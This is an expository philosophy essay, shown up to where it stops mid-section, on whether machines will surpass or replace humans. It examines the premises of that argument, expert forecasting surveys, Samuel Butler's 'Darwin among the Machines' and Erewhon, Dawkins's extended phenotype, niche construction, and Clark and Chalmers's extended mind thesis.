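# Will machines supersede human ability in every domain?

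## What does it mean to say that machines will supersede human ability?

The claim that machines will supersede human ability is a prediction about technology that rests on a philosophical argument. The English writer Samuel Butler published a version of it in 1863, before electronic computers existed. Its defenders usually start from the premise that machines are as natural a product of human activity as anything else people do, and conclude that machines will outdo their makers at everything. Opponents hold that people and machines differ in kind, so machines either cannot match people or cannot replace them even where they perform better.

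To supersede people can mean to do something better than they do, or to take their place. A forklift can lift more than any weightlifter, but people still lift weights for sport. Automatic telephone exchanges, however, put switchboard operators out of work. In this section, "surpassing" means that machines do a task better than people do. "Replacement" means that machines take over the roles, decisions or position that people hold, which is a matter of power and place rather than performance.

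### Four claims that travel together

Arguments for supersession usually contain four claims, and speakers slide from one to the next without marking the joins.

One claim, about origin, is that machines are a natural product of human activity, as a nest is of a bird's. A second, about identity, is that human beings are not distinct from their tools. A milder version of this, the continuity claim, is that humans, tools and machines belong to one series with no sharp break. A third claim, about performance, is that machines will surpass people at every task, and a fourth, about power, is that machines will replace people.

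One can accept some of these claims and reject others. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026), who write from the study of art and from mathematics, call AI "a natural evolution of human tools", which is almost word for word the claim about origin. They also argue that people must keep the development of AI centred on human needs, and the claim about origin doesn't rule this out.

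### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case for supersession looks roughly like this.

1. Human beings are part of nature, so the machines they make are natural products too.
2. People have always absorbed their tools into their lives and work, and no sharp line divides a person from a tool.
3. Machines keep improving, and in one domain after another they have come to do better than people.
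4. The improvement will continue until no domain is left.
5. Therefore machines will surpass people in every domain.
6. Whatever does everything better than people will take over the roles, decisions and position that people hold.
7. Therefore machines will replace people.

Even if machines are natural, as premise 1 says, it does not follow that the distinction between people and tools is blurred, as premise 2 says. A nest is as natural as the bird that built it, but the two are still distinct. Neither premise implies anything about performance, because a wooden spoon is as much a product of human activity as a supercomputer, and we don't expect it to surpass human ability.

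The conclusion about every domain also does not follow from past gains without premise 4, which projects those gains forward. Progress could level off, or the remaining domains could differ from those in which machines have already surpassed humans.

To infer that machines will replace people from the fact that they surpass them, we need premise 6, which people often leave unstated. Chess is a reason to examine that premise closely. As Klowden and Tao point out, no grandmaster has been able to beat a chess engine for decades, yet people still play chess, and they train with the engines. Machines can also replace people without surpassing them. A firm may replace a receptionist with a telephone menu because the menu costs less, even though it does the job worse.

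Premise 2 is also in tension with the conclusion in step 7. If no line divides people from their tools, whatever machines achieve counts as a human achievement, and it is hard to say who would be replacing whom. Someone who accepts both premise 2 and the conclusion has to explain how machines become separate from people. The continuity claim does not explain this by itself, but an explanation may well exist, since one species can descend from another by small steps and still drive it to extinction.

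The premises also require different kinds of evidence. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to break down opinions about AI from the Lex Fridman interview podcast into five types of premise: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and value judgements. Opposing speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. On human extinction and jobs, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, while definitions and values mattered more in disputes about machine companionship. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the models had to infer many of the premises, including the roughly 40 per cent of definitional premises that speakers left unspoken.

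The same sorting works on the list above. What counts as part of a person (premise 2) is largely a matter of definition. The record of machine gains is a present fact that anyone can check, its continuation is a forecast, and the step from better performance to control is a causal belief. The list contains no value judgement about whether replacement would be bad.

### Ability, domain and "every"

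An ability is a capacity to reliably produce results of a stated quality under stated conditions. A single success or failure is not enough to show whether a person or machine has it. A domain is a group of tasks that share a standard of success, such as chess, translation or surgery.

Where one domain ends and the next begins is partly a choice, and that choice affects whether a machine counts as having surpassed people. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, quotes the researcher Karen Levy on what truck drivers do. They drive, but they also inspect the truck twice a day, keep refrigerated food at the right temperature, make repairs, talk to customers and do paperwork. A machine could surpass people at motorway driving and still not do most of these other tasks.

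A claim about "every domain" is very strong, because a single exception refutes it. The phrase is also ambiguous. It can mean that for each domain some machine will do better than people, or that one machine will do better than people in all of them. A chess engine, a translation program and a surgical robot could satisfy the weaker reading for three domains without bringing the stronger one any nearer. In the survey behind *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), respondents gave separate forecasts for narrow systems that would collectively manage 50, 90 or 99 per cent of human tasks, and for broadly capable systems that would manage 90 or 99 per cent.

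The other ambiguity is about time, because the list of things people do changes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that as automation makes a task cheap, people turn to other tasks, perhaps ones that do not exist yet, so human labour could remain useful even if machines one day did everything people do now. This argument counts against the claim that machines will surpass human ability only if people are better than machines at the new tasks, which the arrival of new tasks does not guarantee.

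### Better than whom?

To claim that a machine is better, one must compare it with one of three alternatives: an unaided human, meaning a person who works without that machine; a human with tools, which may include the machine itself; or a human and the machine working together. The last comparison tests whether the person adds anything to what the machine does alone.

Multiplication shows how much this matters. To multiply 4,738 by 6,291 with pencil and paper, a person has to find sixteen single-digit products, keep track of the carries and add up four rows. That takes a minute or more, with a fair chance of a mistake. A pocket calculator gives 29,806,758 at once. Calculating machines surpassed unaided humans at this task long ago.

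If the person has a calculator, they get 29,806,758 too. They may lose a few seconds pressing the keys, but they can find any product the calculator can. In the ordinary sense, people are far better at multiplying large numbers than they used to be, and nobody concludes from the existence of calculators that humanity has lost the ability.

The last comparison can involve the same contestants, a calculator and a person with a calculator, but a tie means something different. A tie is good news for people when the worry is that they have lost an ability, but bad news when the question is whether anyone needs the person, since the calculator would have given the same answer alone.

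Let *M* be how well the machine does alone, *g* the gain from whatever a person contributes, and *c* what is lost by involving them, including delay, wages, keying errors and correct answers that they wrongly override. The person and machine together then score *M* + *g* − *c*, which beats the machine alone only when *g* is larger than *c*. For a bare multiplication *g* is zero, but it can be positive for a larger task. Someone who wants to tile a floor, for example, has to know to multiply length by width and that the room has an alcove. A calculator doesn't help with that part, but a program that measured the room from a photograph and ordered the tiles would, and *g* would shrink again. Whether the machine supersedes human ability therefore depends on how the task is defined as well as on what the machine is compared with.

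Narayanan and Kapoor rest much of their case on comparing AI with people who use it. They see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help, because people can make other intelligences part of their own. They allow for exceptions such as chess, where speed is decisive and the human member of a team can hardly do better than defer to the engine. One might object that their claim is nearly true by definition, since anyone who can copy a machine's answer will match it. That is a fair objection about performance, but they are mainly concerned with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A person who can call on a machine and still decide what to do with its answer has lost none of that power, though whether people would keep that decision is a separate question.

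### A strict test: high-level machine intelligence

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will outdo people. Grace and her co-authors have used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence since their first paper on the surveys, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore any part of a task where being human is itself the advantage, such as acceptance as a member of a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

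"Unaided" means that the machine must work without a human operator, so a calculator that waits for someone to press its keys would not qualify. "Every" means that machines must outperform people at each task, not just on average. "Better and more cheaply" sets two requirements, so a machine that did superb work at ruinous expense would fail. The jury clause excludes the cases that matter most to people who believe humans and machines differ in kind. Because only feasibility counts, machines could pass this demanding test while people still held every job. The wording does not specify what equipment the human workers have.

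Respondents do not seem to keep the two ideas apart so clearly. The same surveys include a second milestone, full automation of labour, which arrives when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, the two dates should be close together. In the 2023 survey, however, the date for occupations was about 70 years later. The Hungarian outlet Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the gap was still 56 years in the newest round, which AI Impacts calls *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but the preprint of the 2023 results (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) mentions some possibilities. Respondents may think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task", or they may read the occupation question as one about adoption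 despite the instructions. If the second guess is right, some experts answered a question about surpassing human ability as if it were about replacing workers.

Other researchers have used different standards, sometimes under the same name. Müller and Bostrom's survey from 2012 and 2013, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but used it to mean a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was, and Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have specified "most". *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) quotes a definition of superintelligence from an earlier survey. That definition is much more demanding, because it compares machines with the best human brains in "practically every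 field".

### LLMs, agents, benchmarks and AGI

Much of the current evidence concerns large language models (LLMs). Developers first train these AI systems on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions.

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build agents by giving a model tools such as memory, a web browser and a computer interface, and they call these tools and the code that connects them "scaffolding". There is no settled boundary between agents and other AI systems. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a spectrum with five components: interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Unlike a calculator, an agent can choose its own next step,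 which makes it realistic to compare people with a machine working alone.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. A high score shows that a system does well on those tasks, but not necessarily across the whole domain. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, an LLM from 2023 that reportedly scored among the top 10 per cent of people who sit the American bar exam. They think this reveals very little about whether it could practise law, because the exam rewards subject knowledge more than skills that are harder to test.

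Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. One definition that Narayanan and Kapoor mention requires a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks. Klowden and Tao connect the term with AI that equals or exceeds expert humans "in all practical dimensions", but add that there is no consensus on its precise meaning. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AGI has arrived even if they agree on what current systems can do.

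### The main positions

Klowden and Tao imagine a future in which AI has reached that expert level, and classify how people might respond. Some would fall back on purely technical standards, by which it makes no difference who or what produced a valid proof or a picture that meets the client's brief. Others would give human intellect or creativity a permanent special status, no matter how exactly a machine might reproduce the results, which is one form of the view that humans and machines differ in kind. Enthusiasts expect AI to supersede all human cognitive abilities soon, in the sense of surpassing them, and the more extreme enthusiasts would also welcome the replacement of human intellectual effort.

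Klowden and Tao favour what they call a Copernican view. They suggest that human and artificial intelligence could belong to one category, with many differences between them and neither at the centre, while people stay attached mostly to their own kind. People likewise went on caring more about the Earth than about other planets after astronomers stopped placing it at the centre of the universe.

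Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They accept that its capabilities will likely keep increasing indefinitely, but deny that control must therefore pass to machines. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them.

Two other positions concern the long run. Some people expect humans and machines to merge, which would leave no separate machines to replace humans. Successionists hold that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. This is a value judgement, so someone could accept it while doubting that machines will ever be able to replace humanity, and someone who is sure they will could still dread it.

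## In what sense are machines a natural product of human activity?

The first premise of the argument for supersession is that people are part of nature, so the machines they make are natural too. Samuel Butler drew two incompatible conclusions from this premise within about two years: that machines are a new form of life that will replace people, and that machines are parts of the human body outside the skin and so cannot replace people.

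Butler read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while farming sheep in New Zealand, a year or two after it came out in 1859. The comparison between the history of technology and the history of species predates him. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, names Asa Gray as perhaps the first to make it, when he wrote in 1860 of boats giving rise to other boats. But Butler was among the first to ask at length what such a process would mean for people.

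### Machines as a new kingdom of life

Butler's letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". *Canterbury Pieces*, a later collection of his New Zealand writings, reprints it. Butler treats the lever as the ancestor of all machines and compares it with the machinery of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the time. He writes that the vegetable kingdom grew out of the mineral, that the animal kingdom followed the vegetable, and that a mechanical kingdom has sprung up in the last few ages. He considers the machines of his day only primitive forerunners of those to come.

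In Butler's comparison with Darwin's theory, usefulness to people determines which machines leave descendants, as natural selection does for animals and plants. People copy the designs that serve them and drop the rest. He even finds a vestigial organ, the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe. On early pipes it was broad and flat and kept the hot bowl off the table, but by his day it had become a useless bump. He adds in a footnote that human selection works faster than natural selection but makes mistakes.

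Butler then turns from his theory of how machines change to the question of who will rule. He argues that people are giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, that this power will be to machines what intellect has been to people, and that people will in time be the inferior race. He expects machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines will need people to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. Butler closes the letter by calling for war to the death against every machine and arguing that if this is impossible, people are already slaves.

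No outcome could count against this last argument, because destroying the machines would follow Butler's advice and being unable to destroy them would confirm his diagnosis. If people can't give up machines, they do depend on them, but they also depend on wheat, which doesn't govern them. Butler also needed a reason to think that machines would end up in charge, and in 1863 he didn't have one. If usefulness to people decides which machines survive, one would expect machines to become better servants.

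### Machines as limbs

In "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night-work"), published in the *Press* on 29 July 1865, Butler argues that machines are limbs that people add to their bodies by forethought. Without admitting that he is answering himself, he corrects "a previous correspondent" who had treated machines as animals and expected them to triumph over humanity. He calls a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal", meaning a mammal equipped with machines, and describes a train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once.

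Machines also change the people who use them. Butler imagines an ape that carried a stick for so many generations that its descendants came to stand upright. They then used the stick as a weapon and a lever, their hands brought them more to examine, and their minds grew along with their bodies. This account of how walking began is guesswork. The oldest stone tools found so far are about 3.3 million years old, and human ancestors walked upright well before that, although a wooden stick would have left no trace. Butler's general idea has held up better. People are born among devices that earlier generations made, and Butler thinks these devices shape them as their parents do.

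Butler sees continuity between people and their tools, but he thinks people differ in kind from other animals because only people deliberately invent new limbs. He sees only differences of degree in flesh, senses and appetites. A spade is natural in the sense that a natural creature made it, but somebody thought of it, whereas chance and death shaped a lion's claws.

For Butler, a rich man has more limbs than a poor man because he can attach part of a steamship to himself whenever he wants to travel. Butler calls the rich man "more highly organised", a mock-scientific phrase, but adds that this does not make him the better man.

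### The two theories in *Erewhon*

In *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about an imaginary country, Butler gave each theory to a different writer and had them argue. A traveller learns that a treatise had persuaded the Erewhonians to destroy most of their machinery some five hundred years earlier. He translates the treatise as "The Book of the Machines".

"The Book of the Machines" begins with the earth as a hot, lifeless ball. An observer who knew no science would have been sure that nothing conscious could ever come of it, yet consciousness came. Machines that show little sign of mind today may likewise be the ancestors of machines that have one. The treatise then turns to a plant that closes on flies but ignores raindrops, and a potato that sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the light. If such behaviour involves a little consciousness, a steam engine may have the germ of it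 too. If it involves none, then conscious people are descended from things without any, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

This is a good argument about possibility, because it blocks the step from "no machine is conscious" to "no machine could ever be". But it gives no reason to expect conscious machines, since the same hot ball also produced many rocks that never became conscious. The treatise's best evidence that machines can surpass people is that calculating machines already did sums faster and more accurately than any prize student, which requires no consciousness.

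He next answers the objection that machines cannot be a form of life because they have no reproductive system. Red clover cannot reproduce unless a humble bee (a bumblebee) fertilises it, he argues, but nobody concludes that red clover has no reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the reproductive system of machines. A machine that makes thimbles is not itself a thimble, but he notes that butterflies don't produce butterflies directly either, since their eggs become caterpillars first. He suggests thinking of a steam engine as a city whose parts each have their own special breeders, so that a complex machine has many parents where an animal has two.

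The clover does show that a species can reproduce even if it needs another species' help. But the bee only carries pollen. The instructions for building a clover plant are inside the pollen and the seed, whereas those for a steam engine are in drawings and in engineers' heads. An engineer therefore does what the bee does and most of what the clover does. A defender of the treatise could reply that it doesn't matter where the instructions are kept as long as someone keeps copying them. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim, because the design is then what reproduces, and the iron engine is only something people make from it.

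The argument about dependence matters most to the question of whether machines will replace people. Critics of the treatise say that a machine exists only as long as it is useful, so it must always remain a servant. The treatise answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". It argues that if every machine disappeared overnight, along with machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics, humanity would be extinct in six weeks. It also argues that competition between people drives machines toward mastery. Animals improve by struggling with one another. Machines can't struggle, so people do it for them, because anyone who keeps an inferior machine falls behind a rival who has bought a better one. Each person therefore helps machines improve, whether or not he likes where the improvement leads.

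This explanation fills the gap in the 1863 letter. Machines still survive by being useful, but to each owner separately, and the owners' choices can add up to a result that none of them wanted, even if the machines have no desires. Klowden and Tao describe a similar pressure when they compare competition over AI to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves everyone worse off. They think it has pushed people and organisations to adopt AI tools before weighing the drawbacks. Whether Butler's version holds depends on how markets and states behave, not on whether machines are natural. The six-week famine proves less than it seems to, since the treatise acknowledges that machines depend on people just as much.

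He also concedes that machines differ from people. He describes the difference between a man's life and a machine's as "rather of degree than of kind, though differences in kind are not wanting". He grants that machines are less versatile than people and cope badly with unexpected events, but attributes this to their being in their infancy.

The novel contains only one serious reply to the treatise, the theory of 1865. It describes man as a "machinate mammal" who leaves many of his limbs lying about the world. When a man digs with a spade, the shaft is an extra length of bone and the iron plate is a new kind of hand. A leg is only a better wooden leg than anyone can make. The reply also warns of a different danger from the treatise's. Because machines make people's powers more equal, the physically weak could stop losing out, and the human body could shrink to a useless remnant. The Erewhonians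 side with the treatise and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years, a figure they settle on after a long quarrel about whether to spare a type of mangle that washerwomen used.

The reply explains well what a spade is, but it doesn't answer the argument from competition, because people can be under pressure to acquire limbs as much as anything else. The reply also suits some machines better than others. A spade works only when somebody digs, and its power comes from the digger's food. Steam engines, as the treatise had noted, have "stomachs of their own" and burn their fuel themselves. A machine resembles a limb less as it does more of the work without a person.

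### What Butler said he meant

Some reviewers took the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* as an attempt to ridicule Darwin. Samuel Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, calling the theory that machines will supplant humanity "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first worked it out for fun, and had put it in the novel to show how plausible an absurd idea becomes with a little ingenuity and distortion. His real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler defended Christianity by comparing it with the order of nature. In a preface added to the novel a month later, Samuel Butler hinted at the same target without naming it and complained of the "specious misuse of analogy".

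Butler's later account, in *Unconscious Memory* (1880), is somewhat less dismissive. He recalled that he had started by asking whether a living thing might simply be a very complicated mechanism. If so, he saw no reason why machines could not become complicated enough to count as alive. He reasoned seriously about this, though he was soon joking about it. He then moved to the view that machines are limbs, which he says he believed more. That view got only a couple of pages in the novel because he had lost his copy of the letter, and because "there was more amusement in the other view". His memory is not entirely reliable here, since he places the second letter days or weeks after the first, but the one that survives is from 1865. By 1880 he had come to think that the line between living and lifeless matter was arbitrary, and that every molecule was alive to some degree.

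Butler, who made the best-known early case for replacement, said he didn't believe it. That doesn't make his arguments bad, and later readers, including Alan Turing, found a use for them. But Butler's complaint about analogy is worth taking seriously. His treatise keeps moving from ways machines already resemble living things, such as burning fuel, to ways they don't yet, such as breeding or ruling, and each resemblance needs its own evidence.

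### Organs outside the body

Alfred Lotka, an American mathematician who helped to found population biology, later worked on the theory that Butler preferred. In "The Law of Evolution as a Maximal Principle" (1945), he called the development of artificial aids to the senses and limbs "exosomatic evolution", meaning evolution outside the body, and observed that it is far faster than the evolution of anatomy. He sorted an organism's equipment into receptors, which take in information; effectors, which act on the world; and adjustors, which connect the two by working out what to do. A microscope is then an artificial receptor, a spade is an artificial effector, and a computer does some of the work of an adjustor.

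Lotka's vocabulary describes how human powers have grown, but it doesn't provide a test for whether an object is part of an organism or something the organism uses. Richard Dawkins proposed one in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). An organism's phenotype is the set of traits its genes help produce, such as eye colour or wing shape. Dawkins argued that a gene's effects can extend beyond the organism's body. A caddis-fly larva builds a case from small stones, and if genetic differences between larvae lead to different cases, the case is as much part of the larva's phenotype as its legs are.

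Under Dawkins's test, an object is part of its builders' extended phenotype if differences in the object come partly from differences in the builders' genes and also affect how many copies of those genes reach later generations. In "Extended Phenotype – But Not Too Extended" (2004), Dawkins insisted on the second condition, arguing that an object qualifies only if it could be an adaptation that benefits the gene variants responsible for it.

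A beaver's dam plausibly passes this test. The pond behind it protects the beavers' lodge from predators and lets them reach food by water, so a beaver that builds a better dam should leave more young. Dam-building also seems to depend heavily on inheritance. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers without adults and found that they still built dams. This shows that dam-building is largely innate, which is only indirect evidence that genetic differences make some dams better than others. But natural selection could hardly have produced such elaborate behaviour without such differences.

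Differences between hammers don't come from differences between their makers' genes. A carpenter's hammer has a claw and a metalworker's usually has a rounded end because the two trades need different things. If two babies had been swapped at birth, each would have grown up to make the hammers of the family that raised it. A good hammer may help its owner feed more children, but no gene for that design spreads as a result. Genes do help to build a hand that can grip and a brain that can learn from others, and people have learned to use these to make hammers.

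Early humans made stone hand axes to broadly the same pattern for more than a million years, across Africa and much of Eurasia. In "The Acheulean Handaxe" (2016), Corbey and colleagues argued that this is surprisingly little variation if people learned the design only through teaching and imitation, and that genes may have partly fixed the form. Other archaeologists think that imitation and the demands of the task are enough to explain it. If genes did partly fix the form, the hand axe was more like a beaver's dam than a modern hammer is.

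A data centre, the building full of computers on which AI systems run, fails this test even more clearly. Thousands of people contribute to one, and there is no reason to think that the layout of its cooling system depends on a variant in an engineer's genes. Dawkins excluded buildings in general because their success or failure does not change how common their architects' genes are, and the same is true of data centres and their designers.

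Dawkins suggested in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that ideas and skills, which he called memes, also spread by copying. A data centre might therefore still be an extended phenotype, but of a set of engineering ideas. It would then belong to a lineage of designs rather than to the human organism, which is not what the defender of the limb theory wanted. This view is a return to the mechanical kingdom of Butler's first letter.

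### How tools changed their makers

A looser biological idea fits human technology better. In *Niche Construction* (2003), John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman studied how organisms change their surroundings and so change the natural selection that acts on them or on other species. Later generations can inherit the altered surroundings along with their genes. The activity need not be genetic, so activities that people learn from each other also count.

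Dairy farming is the standard human example of a practice that is learned, not genetically inherited, but still changes which genes spread. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning. In several populations that kept herds and drank milk, gene variants that preserve this ability into adulthood became common.

Richard Wrangham made a larger claim of this kind in *Catching Fire* (2009). Cooking softens food and makes more of its energy available, so he argued that it allowed human ancestors to evolve smaller teeth and guts and to feed a larger brain. The timing is the weak point in his argument, because he links cooking with the rise of *Homo erectus* nearly two million years ago, but the earliest widely accepted traces of fire in places where people lived are only about one million years old. Cutting and pounding food with stone tools would also have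 reduced chewing, and those tools are certainly old enough. Even if Wrangham is wrong about the date, Butler's general point about his ape and its stick still holds, because tools helped to shape the human body.

It is hard to say whether a data centre is niche construction in this sense. Data centres change people's surroundings, but they have existed for only a few decades, and a change in which human genes do well takes many generations to show up. Dawkins also objected to the idea of niche construction itself. Every organism changes its surroundings, often only as a side effect, and he thought the word "construction" hid the difference between a side effect and a dam that exists because it benefits its builder.

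Biology therefore supports a modest version of the first premise, that machines come from a species that earlier tools helped to shape. Biology does not show that a machine is part of the human organism in the way that a dam is part of a beaver's phenotype, although there may be other grounds for counting some tools as parts of a person. Under the extended mind thesis, for instance, this depends on how the person uses the tool, not on genes.

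### Is AI one more tool in the series?

Even if every machine has the same kind of origin, a new one can do something that no earlier one did. Klowden and Tao count AI as a continuation of earlier tools, but argue that those tools mostly changed the secondary parts of intellectual work. The printing press, for example, transformed how ideas spread, but people still had to think of them. The internet and typesetting software similarly changed how scientists share their ideas.

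Klowden and Tao argue that modern AI can automate large parts of the creative process itself. Until recently, a finished proof was good evidence that someone had worked through the reasoning needed to find it, and a landscape painting usually drew on someone's experience of a place. Now a program can produce either without that reasoning or experience, though it has learned from a great many human examples. Klowden and Tao call this an unprecedented decoupling between the form of such work and the thinking that used to produce it.

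The break with the past may not be so clean. Klowden and Tao themselves discuss the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians proved it in 1976 using a computer that checked more cases than anyone could check by hand. This checking was part of the proof itself, and many mathematicians were uneasy about it until the field worked out standards for such results. But the mathematicians had chosen the strategy and decided which cases the computer should check, so the proof seems to fall between the printing press and a system that also finds the argument.

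In Lotka's terms, people have started to build adjustors that do much more of the adjusting. Someone who calls AI "just another tool" may be right about its origins without knowing what it can do.

### Do technologies evolve, or do people evolve them?

One objection to any claim that machines evolve is that people direct the changes. In nature, variations arise regardless of whether they will be useful, and no one chooses which survive. Engineers, by contrast, change designs to solve problems, and buyers decide whether they want the results. On this view, people develop machines as a cook develops a recipe, and could choose to stop doing so.

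The first half of the objection would also rule out evolution in domestic animals. Darwin opened the *Origin* with pigeons and other domestic animals, whose breeders choose the parents with great care, and nobody denies that pigeons evolve. Choices can also accumulate without anyone foreseeing the outcome. The first people to hitch an ox to a plough were not planning the tractor. Butler's pipe is a smaller example, since its makers kept reproducing a feature after it had lost its purpose.

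The objection is stronger when applied to copying. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds will mate, but pigeons would still reproduce if breeders lost interest, whereas hammers need people to make them. Designs also combine in ways that pigeons can't. An engineer can borrow from a clock, a loom and a cannon for a single machine, so Butler's remark that machines have many parents is more accurate than his comparison with clover. I think technology evolves in a loose but useful sense, because it has descent, variation and selection, but people still supply much of what a living thing supplies for itself.

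People's contribution could change. A machine that designed and built its successors without help would answer the objection, because people would have little left to do in the process. Until then, "machines are evolving" is shorthand for something people are doing, often without coordinating and sometimes without wanting the result.

### What follows from "natural"

In his essay "Nature" (1874), John Stuart Mill distinguished two meanings of "nature". The word can refer to everything that happens according to the laws of nature, including what people do, or only to what happens without human intervention. Machines are natural in the first sense but, by definition, not in the second.

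The first premise is therefore true, but only in a sense of "natural" that excludes nothing. If a steam engine is natural because natural creatures made it, then a law against steam engines is natural too, and so is a hammer used to smash one. The Erewhonians acted as naturally when they destroyed their machines as their ancestors had when they built them. Mill pointed out that advising people to follow nature in this sense is meaningless, since they can't do anything else.

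Calling machines natural doesn't support a forecast either. Butler's treatise bases its warning on the speed of their progress. Conscious beings have existed for perhaps twenty million years, it says, and machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand, so what will they become in another twenty million? This argument extrapolates from a trend, and it would be just as strong or weak if machines weren't a natural product of human activity. Natural lineages don't always advance. Some stay much the same for ages, and others die out, as the ichthyosaurs did in Butler's example. He thought in 1863 that watches might drive clocks to extinction, but clocks still exist more than 160 years later.

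People also wrongly conclude that because machines are natural, they are inevitable. Klowden and Tao think there is no practical way to reverse the spread of AI, but their reason is that it is already in wide use. They contrast it with stem cell research, which developed slowly enough for people to argue about it before it spread. Both technologies are equally natural, so naturalness cannot explain why one was easier to control.

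Approval also needs a separate argument. In *Erewhon*, some people are content to become to the machines what dogs and horses are to people, because they expect to be well fed and well treated. The Erewhonian who wrote the treatise recoils from the thought that machines might supersede his race as he would from the thought that his remote ancestors were anything other than human. Butler's readers could see the joke, since Darwin had given them good reason to think that their remote ancestors were not human. Horror would no more prevent replacement than it changes that ancestry. The contented Erewhonians at least give a reason for their view, that people would be better off. One can dispute that by asking what a good life for a person requires, and the answer does not depend on whether the machines in charge are natural.

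## Do humans stay distinct from the tools they use?

There is no biological reason to count a hammer as part of the carpenter who swings it, but some philosophers think the way a person uses a tool can make it part of them. According to the extended mind thesis, a notebook or a computer can be literally part of someone's mind if it does for them what a part of the brain does for other people. If the thesis is true, it supports premise 2 of the argument for supersession, that no sharp line divides a person from a tool, but it is less clear whether it supports the argument's conclusion.

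### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, begins with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape mentally, which takes about a second for a quarter turn, or press a button to rotate it on screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. These timings come from David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that players often press the button to work out whether a shape will fit, not just to put it in position.

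Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would say that the implant's work is part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that the button's work should count too, because it is the same work. Objecting that the button is outside the skull assumes that location matters, which is the point in dispute. They propose a rule now known as the parity principle: if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happens in their head, we should also call it that when it happens elsewhere.

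Clark and Chalmers's argument covers beliefs as well as thinking as a process, and the philosopher Brie Gertler regards the part about beliefs as more contentious. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook.

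Nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by saying she believed only that the address was in her memory, so we have no more reason to say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin who is physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, but who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. If the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is on 51st Street, then two people with identical brains can have different beliefs.

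Four features of Otto's case make Clark and Chalmers confident about it:

- Constancy. Otto rarely acts on a matter that the notebook covers without consulting it.
- Access. He can get at the information easily.
- Trust. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
- Past endorsement. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and wrote it down because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have endorsed something in the past to believe it, since people may pick up beliefs without noticing. They also treat the conditions as matters of degree. Otto can't consult his notebook in the shower, just as Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep. Another person can also meet the conditions. Clark and Chalmers mention Nell Wooden, who remembered people's names at tournaments for her husband, the basketball coach John Wooden.

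Clark and Chalmers limit their thesis by allowing that experiences, such as pain or the look of a painting, may depend on the brain alone.

### Have people always been hybrids?

Otto is ill, so his case doesn't by itself show that healthy people's minds extend beyond their heads. *Natural Born Cyborgs?* (Clark, 2000) argues that everyone is in a position like Otto's. Clark thinks people have been hybrids of biology and technology since they began to speak and count, and that writing, printing and computers continued the process. He developed this theme in the book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003).

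His explanation starts from the theory he favours, that a brain mainly completes patterns, so it recognises faces and catches frisbees easily but struggles with long chains of logic. People get round this by using objects to break a hard problem into easy pieces. In a long multiplication, they multiply one pair of digits at a time in their heads and record the intermediate results on paper.

Even a person working without machines uses many other tools. Someone who multiplies without a calculator still uses numerals, paper and a method that took centuries to develop.

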